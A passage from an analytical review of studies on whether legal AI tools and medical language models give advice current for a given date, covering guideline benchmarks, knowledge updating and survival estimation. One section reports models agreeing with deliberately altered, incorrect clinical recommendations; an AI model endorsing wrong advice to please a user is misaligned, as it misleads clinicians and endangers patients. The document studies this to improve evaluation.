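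The best-known independent test of these products, the Stanford study *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh et al., 2025), is out of date. It found that the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. As LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out, the paper was last updated in May 2024, before LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel in August. Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing during the study.

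Later evaluations have been smaller or have covered other products. In February 2025, three law librarians compared Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and Vincent AI on three research problems. According to LawSites' *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025), they found all three products competent on basic questions but advised lawyers to treat the answers as a starting point.

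In Vals AI's much larger *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and librarians graded answers to about 200 US research questions without knowing who had written them. Three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing from the study. The study therefore provides no evidence on tools backed by Shepard's or KeyCite.

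The scores also don't show how often the products relied on overruled cases. Whether a cited authority "remains good law" is one part of a criterion that makes up 40% of the total. Under the scoring guide, an answer can earn two of the three points for that criterion even if it cites law that has since been amended or superseded. It then loses about 13 points out of 100, plus points for accuracy if the outdated source makes the answer wrong.

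Thomson Reuters has tested its own product, CoCounsel Legal, on a benchmark it designed. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026), the company's vice president for the reliability of CoCounsel, describes a review in which experienced attorneys assessed the product on 50 complex tasks. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of research on legal AI tools, observes that such studies appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each study measures something different.

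A benchmark's reference answers can go out of date before the tools are tested. For example, Vals AI asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer, correct as of March 2025, was three, including Colorado, whose programme was due to end on 1 July. Vals AI collected the responses during the first three weeks of July. ChatGPT, which searched the web, found the two states whose laws were still in force. None of the specialist tools mentioned Colorado or the repeal.

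## Do models give the clinical recommendation that holds at the date in question?

A 45-year-old Korean woman has diabetes, a fatty liver, a waist of 87 cm and a body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) of 24.2. Under the 2022 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, she does not have obesity, because her BMI is below 25. Under the 2024 guideline, which also takes waist measurement into account, she has "clinical obesity". A model can get both answers right only if it connects each rule with its year.

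The case comes from TempoMed-Bench, a benchmark that Guan and colleagues released in May 2026. They collected guidelines from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and used a language model to link each one to earlier guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic. This gave them 3,411 lineages, or sequences of editions. Where they had the full text of both editions, they used one model to find recommendations that had changed and another to check that the old and new versions concerned the same decision for the same patients. They ended up with 721 multiple-choice questions, each of which names the guideline and its year and offers five options: the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible alternatives that neither edition recommends, and "I do not know".

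Models did most of this work, and some of the answers are debatable. Under the 2024 obesity guideline, doctors should confirm excess fat "in addition to BMI" and then look for clinical obesity "regardless of BMI". In the answer key, this includes a woman whose BMI is below 25, but a careful doctor could read "in addition to BMI" as excluding her.

### How often models choose superseded advice

The table shows six of the 14 models. The last column includes only the answers in which the model chose one of the four recommendations.

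| Model | Current | Superseded | Neither | "I do not know" or unusable | Current, among recommendations chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 11.4% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 45.8% | 83% |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 71% |
| MedGemma-4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 58% |

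GPT-5 gave the superseded recommendation for about one question in seven. When it was wrong, it chose the superseded recommendation 84% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if it had picked among the wrong options at random. Part of this excess is to be expected, since a treatment that a medical society once endorsed is a more plausible answer than one it never endorsed. All 721 questions concern advice that changed, so the rate of superseded answers should be much lower for everyday clinical questions. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, and its successors were presumably trained on more of the recent guidelines.

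GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of all 14 models and answered "I do not know" to 37% of the questions, which may have been the harder ones. When it chose a recommendation, it was right slightly more often than GPT-5. Abstaining may be safer for a doctor who can look up the guideline.

Some questions can be answered without knowing the guideline. One, based on a 2023 guideline, asks how a radiotherapy department should replace its paper checklists. The current recommendation is a long option that combines automation with risk analysis and regular updates, while one of the alternatives proposes omitting risk analysis. The question writers also always placed the current recommendation first. Guan and colleagues added two variants of each question with the options rearranged or relabelled, which reduces the advantage for a model that favours the first option but may not remove it.

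### Why models know older medicine better

Clues of this kind help explain why accuracy fell gradually with the guideline's year and did not drop at the training cutoff. A model can guess some recommendations it has never read. It may also have read the trials behind a guideline that appeared after its cutoff, because committees base their advice on research that is already public. A moderate drop would also be hard to detect with so few questions per year. The guidelines date from 2008 to 2026, with an average of about 38 questions per year, and a score based on 38 questions is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

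*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) found a similar decline using Cochrane reviews, which pool the studies on one medical question. For each of 16,501 reviews, the study asked models whether the evidence supports the treatment, refutes it or is insufficient. The models' average scores were lower for reviews from every year after 2016 than for those from any year before, although their training data ran to 2023.

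Vladika and colleagues also counted how often the title of each review occurs in the training data of OLMo 2, which its developers publish. Titles of older reviews tended to appear more often. This supports Guan and colleagues' suggestion that models recall older advice better because it has had more time to spread, though a count for one model cannot prove that frequency causes the better recall.

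Vladika and colleagues' results on changed verdicts are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the models mostly lacked knowledge of both the old and the new verdicts. The verdict had changed on 512 of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and these 512 form a separate test, MedChangeQA. In 2011, for instance, reviewers found too little evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2019 they concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly. Eight models gave the superseded verdict between 32% and 41% of the time, which Vladika and colleagues describe as consistent reliance on outdated knowledge. But guessing among the three verdicts would produce the superseded one 33% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 (41%) and GPT-4o (39%) were a little above that level, while Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 (both 32%)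 were just below it.

### Asking for the older edition

To test whether models can also recall superseded advice, Guan and colleagues changed only the year in each TempoMed question to that of the older guideline, which made the superseded recommendation correct. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on the current guideline, depending on the model. GPT-5's accuracy, excluding answers that chose no recommendation, fell from 79.7% to 37.7%. GPT-4.1's fell from 78.1% to 27.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four recommendations.

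The researchers suggest that training may have made the models forget older medicine. Another possible explanation is that the models gave the year too little weight. If the year had no effect, a model would give the same answer to both versions of a question, and its accuracy on the older guideline would equal the rate at which it had earlier wrongly chosen superseded advice. That rate was 17% for GPT-5 and 19% for GPT-4.1. Both models did better than this, so the year did move GPT-5 towards the older answer in about a fifth of the questions and GPT-4.1 in about a tenth, but for most questions it wasn't enough. The result resembles the newer-law bias in the legal tests.

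### One question for every year from 2000 to 2026

Guan and colleagues then took lineages with exactly two editions. For each year, they asked the model whether it agreed with the older recommendation, and separately with the newer one, according to the most recent guideline published in or before that year. A model with good date consistency should accept the older recommendation and reject the newer one until the year of the update, and do the reverse from then on.

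They report the results as percentages, all of which correspond to whole numbers out of 55 lineages. The table converts them.

| Pattern across the 27 years | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches in the right year | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches in the wrong year | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always prefers the newer advice | 7 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
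| Always prefers the older advice | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Always accepts both | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 29 |
| Always rejects both | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Anything else ("inconsistent") | 43 | 35 | 27 | 32 | 19 |

GPT-5 switched correctly in two lineages (3.6%) and was inconsistent in 78.2%. With so few correct switches, the true rate of correct switching could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 12.5%.

The scoring may also be very strict. Each lineage requires 54 answers, and if the researchers applied their definitions literally, one stray answer makes the whole lineage inconsistent. A model that got each answer right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 54 right in only 6% of lineages. The researchers ran every model except GPT-5 at temperature zero, so some of GPT-5's changes may be random, which may be why it looks the most erratic even though it is the strongest model in the table.

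A more basic problem is that the right answer is unclear for the early years. The oldest superseded guideline in the benchmark dates from 2001, so none of the recorded lineages had begun by 2000. One question is about what a Chinese expert group's most recent guideline "on or before 2000" advised about CT screening for lung cancer. There was probably no such guideline, because the large trial showing that these scans reduce deaths was published in 2011. A well-informed model would answer "no" or "I do not know", but the expected pattern requires it to accept the older recommendation from the first year, so even a perfectly informed model could score zero under a literal reading of the rules.

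Patterns that hold in every year are more trustworthy, because stray answers can hide them but are unlikely to create them. In at least 12 of the 55 lineages, GPT-4.1 preferred the newer advice in all 27 years, including years long before anyone had issued it. In more than half of the lineages, MedGemma-4B accepted both statements in every year, so it was agreeing with whatever it was given. A fairer test would begin in the year of the older guideline, repeat each question several times, and report the share of right answers as well as the number of switches.

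### Mixed results with search tools

Guan and colleagues also connected GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 to two sets of biomedical research tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni, which can search medical databases.

| Model | Tools | Current guideline | Older guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
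| | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |

GPT-5 with ToolUniverse improved clearly, especially on older guidelines, where it still got almost half of the questions wrong. Most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers blame conflicting search results and give an example about follow-up after drug treatment for a rare stomach and bowel tumour. The system found the right Spanish guideline, from 2022, but also several others on the same disease, and answered incorrectly. Conflicting documents are a plausible cause. *HealthContradict* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that specialised biomedical models owe part of their strength to their ability to use correct documents while resisting incorrect ones. But the search record also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the system never read the recommendation. It opened only the guideline's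 abstract, which does not mention follow-up, and the search results contained just a fragment of a sentence about it.

### Can a model apply a change that it has in front of it?

A test from October 2026 removes the search problem by giving the model the relevant text. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, built ChronoEvo from the same collection of guideline lineages as TempoMed-Bench. They kept only pairs in which the later document directly revised the earlier one, and used GPT-5 to extract and verify 1,709 changed recommendations. The model under test received the old recommendation, passages from the new guideline and the year of each, and had to write the updated recommendation concisely. GPT-5 then judged three things:

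- whether the answer **recognised** the revision, meaning that it reflected the general direction of the change;
- whether it was **clinically correct**, meaning consistent with the new recommendation;
- whether it **fully incorporated** the revision, including every clinically important condition, dose and threshold.

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
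| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise the gap between recognition and full incorporation, which was 20 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and larger for all 13 other models. Some gap is almost inevitable because an answer that includes every detail of a change will almost always reflect its direction. Asking for a concise answer also encouraged models to leave out details, and Qwen3-4B, the model the researchers studied most closely, did worse when the new recommendation was long. The passages in its prompt may also have lacked some of the missing details, since GPT-5 checked that the new guideline supported each reference answer but not that those passages contained the whole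 answer.

The middle column matters more to a patient. With the new guidance in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol was still clinically wrong in about 144 of the 1,709 cases, or one in 12. TempoMed-Bench could not have isolated such errors, because a model tested on it may fail only because it has never seen the guideline.

### Which revisions leave old advice behind

Relatively few of Qwen3-4B's incomplete answers contained old advice. The model failed to incorporate the revision fully in 41.5% of cases but retained outdated content in only 5.9% of all answers.

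The rate of outdated content depended on the type of revision. It was about 11% both when a guideline changed the strength of a recommendation, such as from "may consider" to "should offer", and when it extended the advice to more patients, and 9% when it restricted the advice to fewer patients. The rate was 3% for entirely new recommendations, which is unsurprising because there was little old advice to repeat. Changes of strength or patient group leave most of the sentence unchanged, so a model can repeat nearly all of the old wording and miss the one phrase that changed. These comparisons involve small numbers (16 answers for changes of strength), but the differences from new recommendations persisted after the researchers adjusted for the length and similarity of the texts.

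When guidelines replaced one treatment with another, Qwen3-4B recognised 95% of the replacements but fully incorporated only 41%. It fully incorporated 72% of the changes when a guideline only withdrew its advice. To apply a withdrawal, a model only has to drop the old recommendation, while a replacement also requires it to state the new one with all its conditions.

Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence helped a little. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully incorporated the new evidence hardly changed, as expected if most failures were omissions.

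An orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon reviewed 300 responses without seeing GPT-5's grades. They judged that 277 recognised the revision, 238 were clinically correct and 156 incorporated the revision fully. Of the 144 that did not incorporate it fully, 83 were still clinically correct. GPT-5 was slightly more lenient than the surgeons but agreed with them on full incorporation in 85% of cases, which suggests that its grades are a reasonable guide. The sample deliberately included extra cases of the more difficult kinds, and many of the guidelines were outside the surgeons' own fields. The surgeons also took the reference answers as given and did not check whether GPT-5 had extracted them correctly.

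### Agreeing with a recommendation that is wrong

Doctors sometimes ask a model to confirm a plan they already have, so the model has to be able to disagree. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 195 recommendations from current HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote an altered version of each, for example by changing an age limit or a blood sugar threshold. They placed both the original and altered versions in 11 short patient stories, most of which added a possible distraction, such as a patient's own diagnosis. This produced 4,290 scenarios, half of them with the genuine advice.

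GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the genuine recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the altered ones. Ministral-8B rejected 80% of the altered ones, but its average accuracy across the genuine and altered halves was at most about 60%, so it endorsed at most about 40% of the genuine ones. The two models seem to differ mainly in how readily they endorse recommendations.

Wu and colleagues wrote the altered recommendations themselves, and most of these probably never appeared in any guideline, so a model that endorses one is not repeating something it learned before a change point. They first presented the altered recommendations as outdated, but for the conference version of November 2025 they described them as "incorrect" and renamed the benchmark from DriftMedQA to ConflictMedQA. The study is still a useful warning about tests that contain only current recommendations, because a model that agreed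 with everything would get full marks on them.

Supplying current text can also backfire. When the researchers gave Llama-3-8B the two most relevant current recommendations, it accepted both the genuine and the altered version in 70% of the pairs in which it accepted at least one, up from 45%. The versions often differ in a single detail, so the model may have treated the genuine text as support for the altered one.

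### Updating a model by further training

Wu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B to prefer the genuine version of each recommendation until it chose correctly for all 195 pairs. In the patient stories, training alone reduced the share of contradictory endorsements only from 45% to 43%, so memorising the advice was not enough for the model to apply it. Training combined with the supplied text reduced the share to 26%. Because the stories used the same 195 recommendations, the improvement may not extend to guidelines the model has not trained on.

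In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Huang, Quan and colleagues tested whether training on new guidelines helps with separate cases. They used recommendations from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. They selected those that Qwen3-4B had rejected, wrote 2,530 patient cases around them and presented the cases in four formats. In the best format, several similar patients shared one list of answers, so the model had to work out which answer fitted which patient.

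They then tested the model on SEER-Bench, a set of 1,992 cases from an American cancer registry. For each case, the model had to infer part of the tumour's stage, a measure of how far the cancer has spread. They also used HealthBench Professional, which uses real conversations between clinicians and chatbots, to check whether the update had damaged the model's general clinical ability.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Stages correct | HealthBench Professional | Match with old lung cancer answers |
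|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% | 0.247 | 32.7% |
| Trained with shared answer lists | 64.8% | 0.263 | 23.2% |
| Retrieval without training | 59.6% | 0.177 | 25.0% |
| RECIPE, an editing method | 63.8% | 0.099 | 25.6% |
| AlphaEdit, an editing method | 57.9% | 0.087 | 20.8% |

Training improved staging without harming general ability. It also brought a small model close to GPT-5.4, which scored 65.1% without extra training. The editing methods, which try to change individual facts, cut the HealthBench score by more than half.

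It is doubtful that SEER-Bench measures up-to-date knowledge. Its answer key uses the cancer stages in registry data that ends in 2023, and some of those stages have since changed. For example, a 3.5 cm lung tumour that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest was stage IIIA until the end of 2024, and surgery after drug treatment was an option. Since January 2025 it has been stage IIIB, which is usually treated with chemotherapy and radiation instead. Doctors checked every case against the latest guideline and removed those with conflicts. If they did so thoroughly, they removed the patients whose stage has changed, so the benchmark cannot test whether models know the new stages.

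The last column of the table shows agreement with the lung cancer section of MedGUIDE, a benchmark based on NCCN guidelines from 2024. Experts found that 43.8% of that section's answers still agreed with current guidance, compared with 92.2% of the answers on liver cancer. Training on new guidelines therefore lowered the model's MedGUIDE score even as its staging of lung cancer on SEER-Bench improved from 44.8% to 58.4%. A hospital that used MedGUIDE to decide whether to approve the update would have rejected a better model.

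GPT-5.4 matched 82.1% of the old lung cancer answers. If only 43.8% of those answers are still right, it must have given superseded advice on at least 38% of the questions, a problem that Huang, Quan and colleagues do not discuss. The experts may have counted some minor changes as disagreements, but this rate is much higher than GPT-5's 15% on TempoMed-Bench. One possible reason is that TempoMed questions name the year, while a sample question from MedGUIDE gives no date, as is common when a doctor asks about a current patient.

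Neither training study tested whether the updated models could still give the older advice when asked. The fall from 32.7% to 23.2% suggests that training moved Qwen3-4B away from the 2024 answers. That shift is good for patients today, but it makes the model less useful to an expert witness who has to explain a treatment decision from 2024.

### What exam questions leave out about care

A TempoMed question names the guideline, but a doctor usually describes a patient and leaves the choice of guideline to the model. The Korean woman's case would be different in most other countries, where the threshold for obesity is a BMI of 30. A model could put every edition of every guideline in the right order and still use the wrong country's guideline to advise her doctor.

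Medical practice also changes gradually. In 2021, Spanish cancer societies reserved "watch and wait" (monitoring a patient whose rectal tumour has disappeared after treatment instead of operating) for clinical trials and individually selected patients. In 2025, they advised doctors to present it as an option to anyone with a well-documented complete response. A doctor who offered it to a suitable patient in 2024 was not wrong, but a multiple-choice test has to assign one answer to each edition of the guidelines.

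The scores count all errors equally, regardless of the harm they could cause. In 2024, European urologists recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with advanced bladder cancer. They removed the recommendation in 2025, after the drug's US approval for that disease was withdrawn. A model that still suggests the drug could expose a patient to severe side effects without a proven survival benefit. A benchmark would count this error the same as choosing the previous year's advice on radiotherapy checklists.

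Patients often have several illnesses, so advice that is correct under one guideline may conflict with another guideline or with the patient's record. Qu and Färber, in *MediEval*, note that existing tests check medical facts in isolation or assess reasoning about a patient without verifying that it is correct. Consultations also involve more than one question, but *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* notes that most evaluations use a single exchange under ideal conditions, without the misleading context and deference to authority that are common in medicine. For example, a senior doctor who learned the 2022 definition of obesity may tell a model that its answer, based on the 2024 definition, is wrong. None of the guideline tests measured whether the model would keep to that answer.

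## Do models' prognoses keep up with changes in treatment?

Medical societies replace old guidelines on known dates, but nobody replaces survival figures this way. A paper reporting that 4% of patients lived for five years stays online and remains accurate about those patients, even after a better drug has made it a poor guide for anyone diagnosed today.

Survival figures can also change when nobody lives longer. Doctors group cancer patients by stage, and the rules for staging change often. In SEER-Bench, the staging test by Huang and colleagues, 60% of the cases fall under rules that changed in at least three successive revisions. Suppose stage A has 100 patients, of whom 60 have a 50% chance of living five years and 40 have a 30% chance, so its five-year survival rate is 42%. Stage B has 100 patients, each with a 20% chance. If new rules move the 40 sicker patients from A to B, the survival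 rate rises to 50% in A and 23% in B, although no patient's chances have changed.

### Which patients a survival figure describes

Cohort survival estimates follow people diagnosed in certain years, while period estimates count only what happened to patients during recent years, whenever they were diagnosed. *Ovarian cancer survival population differences*, which compares patients in the Philippines and the United States, used records from 1993 to 2002. A cohort estimate of five-year survival would have followed patients diagnosed from 1993 to 1997. The researchers instead used period analysis, which Brenner and Gefeller introduced in 1996, and counted only survival between 1998 and 2002.

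A period estimate of five-year survival multiplies together the chances of surviving each year, taking the first-year chance from recently diagnosed patients and the fifth-year chance from people diagnosed several years earlier. Suppose a new drug raises first-year survival from 50% to 70%, and 80% of the remaining patients survive each later year. The cohort estimate, based on patients who took the old drug, is 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or 20%. The period estimate is 0.7 × 0.8⁴, or 29%.

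According to *Inter-country and ethnic variation in colorectal cancer survival*, several studies have found that period estimates closely predict the survival later observed in patients diagnosed in that period. These estimates can still lag behind a sudden advance in treatment, because the fifth-year figure comes from patients who began treatment before the advance.

### Melanoma before and after immunotherapy

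In 2009, the standard drug for melanoma that had spread to other organs was dacarbazine, a chemotherapy approved in the United States in 1975. *Treatment of Metastatic Melanoma* (2009), a review for cancer doctors, put ten-year survival below 10%. Ipilimumab, the first of a group of drugs that help the immune system attack the tumour, became available in 2011. A trial that enrolled patients in 2013 and 2014 compared ipilimumab with a newer drug, nivolumab, and with the two combined. After ten years, 19% of patients given ipilimumab, 37% of those given nivolumab and 43% of those given both were alive (Wolchok, Chiarion-Sileni and colleagues, 2024, *Final, 10-Year outcomes with nivolumab plus ipilimumab in advanced melanoma*).

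The trial admitted only patients who were still fairly fit, so figures from ordinary care are a useful check. *Long-term survival of stage IV melanoma patients* (Reitmajer, Leiter and colleagues, 2024) reports survival among 640 patients at one German hospital. For the United States, the American Cancer Society gives a figure for the mid-1990s, and *Statistics at a Glance*, from the national cancer registry programme SEER, gives a recent one. The American figures are relative survival, which compares patients' survival with that of similar people without the cancer.

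| Source | Patients with advanced melanoma | Five-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| *Treatment of Metastatic Melanoma* | Older series, spread to the lungs only | 4% |
| American Cancer Society | US registries, mid-1990s | 16% |
| Reitmajer and colleagues | German hospital, reached stage IV in 2014–2017 | 32% |
| SEER | US registries, 2016–2022 | 34% |
| Wolchok and colleagues | Trial, ipilimumab | 26% |
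| | Trial, nivolumab | 44% |
| | Trial, both drugs | 52% |

An otherwise healthy 55-year-old woman whose melanoma has spread to her lungs might ask a model how long she is likely to live. If the model relied on the 2009 review, its answer would be that half of such patients die within about eight months and 4 in 100 live for five years. In the trial, half of the patients who received both drugs were still alive after about six years. The true difference is smaller, because the trial also included patients with other patterns of spread and left out the frailest. Still, judging by the registry and hospital figures, about a third of patients now live for five years. A woman who believed the older figures might refuse a treatment that could give her many more years.

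A model could also make the opposite mistake and give false hope, for example by quoting 52% to a frail patient who could not tolerate both drugs. Patients in the three trial groups began treatment at about the same time but had different outcomes, so the prognosis depends on more than the year.

Better treatment is probably the main reason the American figures have risen. Kratzer, a researcher on the American Cancer Society's annual report, told OncLive (2026) that treatment had contributed most to the gains in survival among patients whose cancer has spread. Some of the rise may come from better scans, which find small tumours in other organs and so add healthier patients to this group.

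### Calibration drift in older risk scores

Hospitals used statistical models to predict death long before language models existed, and many of those statistical models have gone out of date. Researchers judge them on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. Researchers often measure it with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is the match between predicted risks and actual death rates. For example, about ten of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% should die. Calibration drift is the loss of that match as patients and treatments change.

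A simple check is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of deaths that occurred divided by the number the model predicted. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened to EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. The data cover 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

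| | Average predicted risk | Observed deaths | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the study (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% | 0.73 |
| End of the study (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% | 0.37 |

By the end of the study period, EuroSCORE predicted 76 deaths per 1,000 operations, but the actual number was 28. The predictions rose because surgeons were operating on older patients, while better surgery and anaesthesia reduced actual deaths. EuroSCORE's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so a hospital that checked only how well the model ranked patients by risk would have missed the growing overprediction. The drift continued after 2011. For patients in their seventies, figures in *Cardiac surgery in older patients* imply that the ratio of actual to predicted deaths fell from 0.65 in 2002 to 0.28 in 2016.

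More flexible methods do not prevent this. Van Calster and colleagues also describe models that predicted kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals. The models were built on patients admitted in 2003, using methods from simple regression to neural networks, and all of them increasingly overestimated the risk over the next nine years.

A model can predict poorly for reasons other than age. EuroSCORE II, the replacement, predicted that 3.1% of patients at a Latin American heart centre would die between 2019 and early 2026, but 7.9% did, according to *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk*. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 2.5, with no clear trend over the years, so the model was probably a poor fit for that hospital's patients from the start.

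Statisticians can correct drift in a clinical prediction model by refitting it to recent patients. The developers of QRISK, a British risk score, now do this every year, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. A language model is harder to correct because its estimates draw on text from many decades, and nobody can list the patients behind them. A hospital could still adjust the model's answers to match outcomes among its own recent patients, but it would have to recheck the adjustment after every model update.

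### How well language models estimate survival

The most relevant study of a current model is *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026). The researchers turned patient records into short descriptions and asked GPT-5.6 Sol for the probability that each patient would still be alive at half-year intervals up to ten years. Each patient had one of five cancers, and the records came from two American collections, MSK-CHORD and the Providence hospital network. For comparison, they trained random survival forests, which combine many decision trees, on other patients from the same collections.

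The table shows the three groups with reported numerical values for both main measures. Concordance is similar to the AUROC and is roughly the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order.

| Patients | Average error, GPT-5.6 Sol | Average error, forest | Concordance, GPT-5.6 Sol | Concordance, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 years | 2.16 years | 0.72 | 0.76 |
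| Lung, Providence | 4.70 years | 4.32 years | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Prostate, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 years | 6.58 years | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues call the errors surprisingly competitive, which is true for a model with no special training, but they are still large for a patient. The average error in the first row is almost as long as the 2.5 years for which the records follow a patient on average. The errors are also partly estimates, because many patients were still alive and the researchers had to project when they would die.

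GPT-5.6 Sol ranked patients less well than the forest for every cancer in both collections. It also failed a calibration test in all ten groups, while the forest passed in six. The paper's discussion describes the language model as well calibrated in two groups, but its results table contradicts this. With hundreds or thousands of patients in each group, the test can detect small calibration errors, so failing it does not show how far off the probabilities were.

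Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, studied a shorter horizon with a small open model, Qwen3-8B. The model used discharge summaries from a Boston hospital to predict whether cancer patients would die within 90 days. The patient died within that time in 16% of the 5,666 test cases.

The model ranked these patients well, with an average AUROC of 0.83 under one wording of the question and 0.86 under a slightly different one. The second score was about as good as those of simple statistical models trained on the hospital's own records. But at the usual cut-off of 50%, the model predicted death for 69% of patients under the first wording and 36% under the second. A doctor who took these answers literally would have greatly overestimated how many patients would die.

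The researchers then showed the model five earlier patients, with their outcomes, before each case. Predictions of death fell to 18%, close to the true rate, but the ranking became worse. The model's estimates rose and fell with the number of deaths among the five examples, even when the researchers picked the examples at random. A hospital that took its examples from records made before an effective new drug would show the model too many deaths and probably raise its estimates, though Zhan and colleagues did not test this.

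Neither study compared the model with doctors. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used language models to predict people's ten-year risk of heart disease. In one, GPT-4 ranked people's risk about as well as established clinical scores. The other found that an older model's predictions were poorly calibrated.

Other cancer studies measure something further from a prognosis. *Large language model trained on clinical oncology data predicts cancer progression* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.97 on radiologists' notes from 4,002 patients. Such notes often state whether a tumour has grown, so the score may reflect the model's ability to read that statement more than its ability to forecast. *Cancer type, stage and prognosis assessment from pathology reports using LLMs* tested whether models could judge from 593 reports if a patient would outlive the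 average for the disease, and most models struggled. That average rises as treatment improves, so the correct answer for the same report could be different ten years later.

### No test by year of treatment

None of these studies varied the year of treatment or reported results separately for patients treated after the model's training cutoff. Both larger studies divided their patients at random, so every group mixes earlier and later patients. The Providence records include treatments begun as early as 2000, but the sample description that Zambrano Chaves and colleagues published includes no year, only that the patient "has received prior treatment". A model cannot determine from such a description whether a patient had chemotherapy in 2003 or immunotherapy in 2020.

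GPT-5.6 Sol underestimated longer-term survival for nearly all the cancers. Relying on old papers would cause this error, but so might a general tendency toward pessimistic predictions, or sources that described sicker patients than these hospitals treat. Comparing the error for patients treated in different years would help distinguish these explanations.

Two other studies come close to testing whether models' prognoses keep up with changes in treatment. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gave a system that predicts death older snapshots of the medical literature, and the system's performance fell only modestly. The experiment changed the age of the documents but not the dates of the patients' treatment.

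*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested models on events after their training cutoffs, but the events were cancer trials finishing or stopping early. On trials that ended after GPT-5.5's cutoff, its AUROC was 0.65, about 0.20 lower than on the main test set. This may be because it couldn't recall the outcomes from training, or because the later trials were harder to predict. Claude, which has a later cutoff, also did worse on these trials, at 0.72, but it scored 0.82 on the 43 trials that ended after its own cutoff. That score is very uncertain because only nine of the 43 had stopped early.

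The guideline benchmarks cannot show whether a model's prognoses keep up with changes in treatment. A model might correctly state that nivolumab has replaced dacarbazine and still quote survival from the dacarbazine years, because the change in treatment and the survival figures come from different papers. A direct test would describe the same melanoma patient several times, changing only the year and the drugs available, and check whether the model's survival estimate rose by about the right amount. Registries could supply the survival figures for comparison. *Evolving patterns in systemic treatment utilization and survival among older patients* already groups American melanoma patients by year of diagnosis (2008–2010, 2011–2014 and 2015–2019) to match the arrival of new drugs.

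### How an answer can state its era

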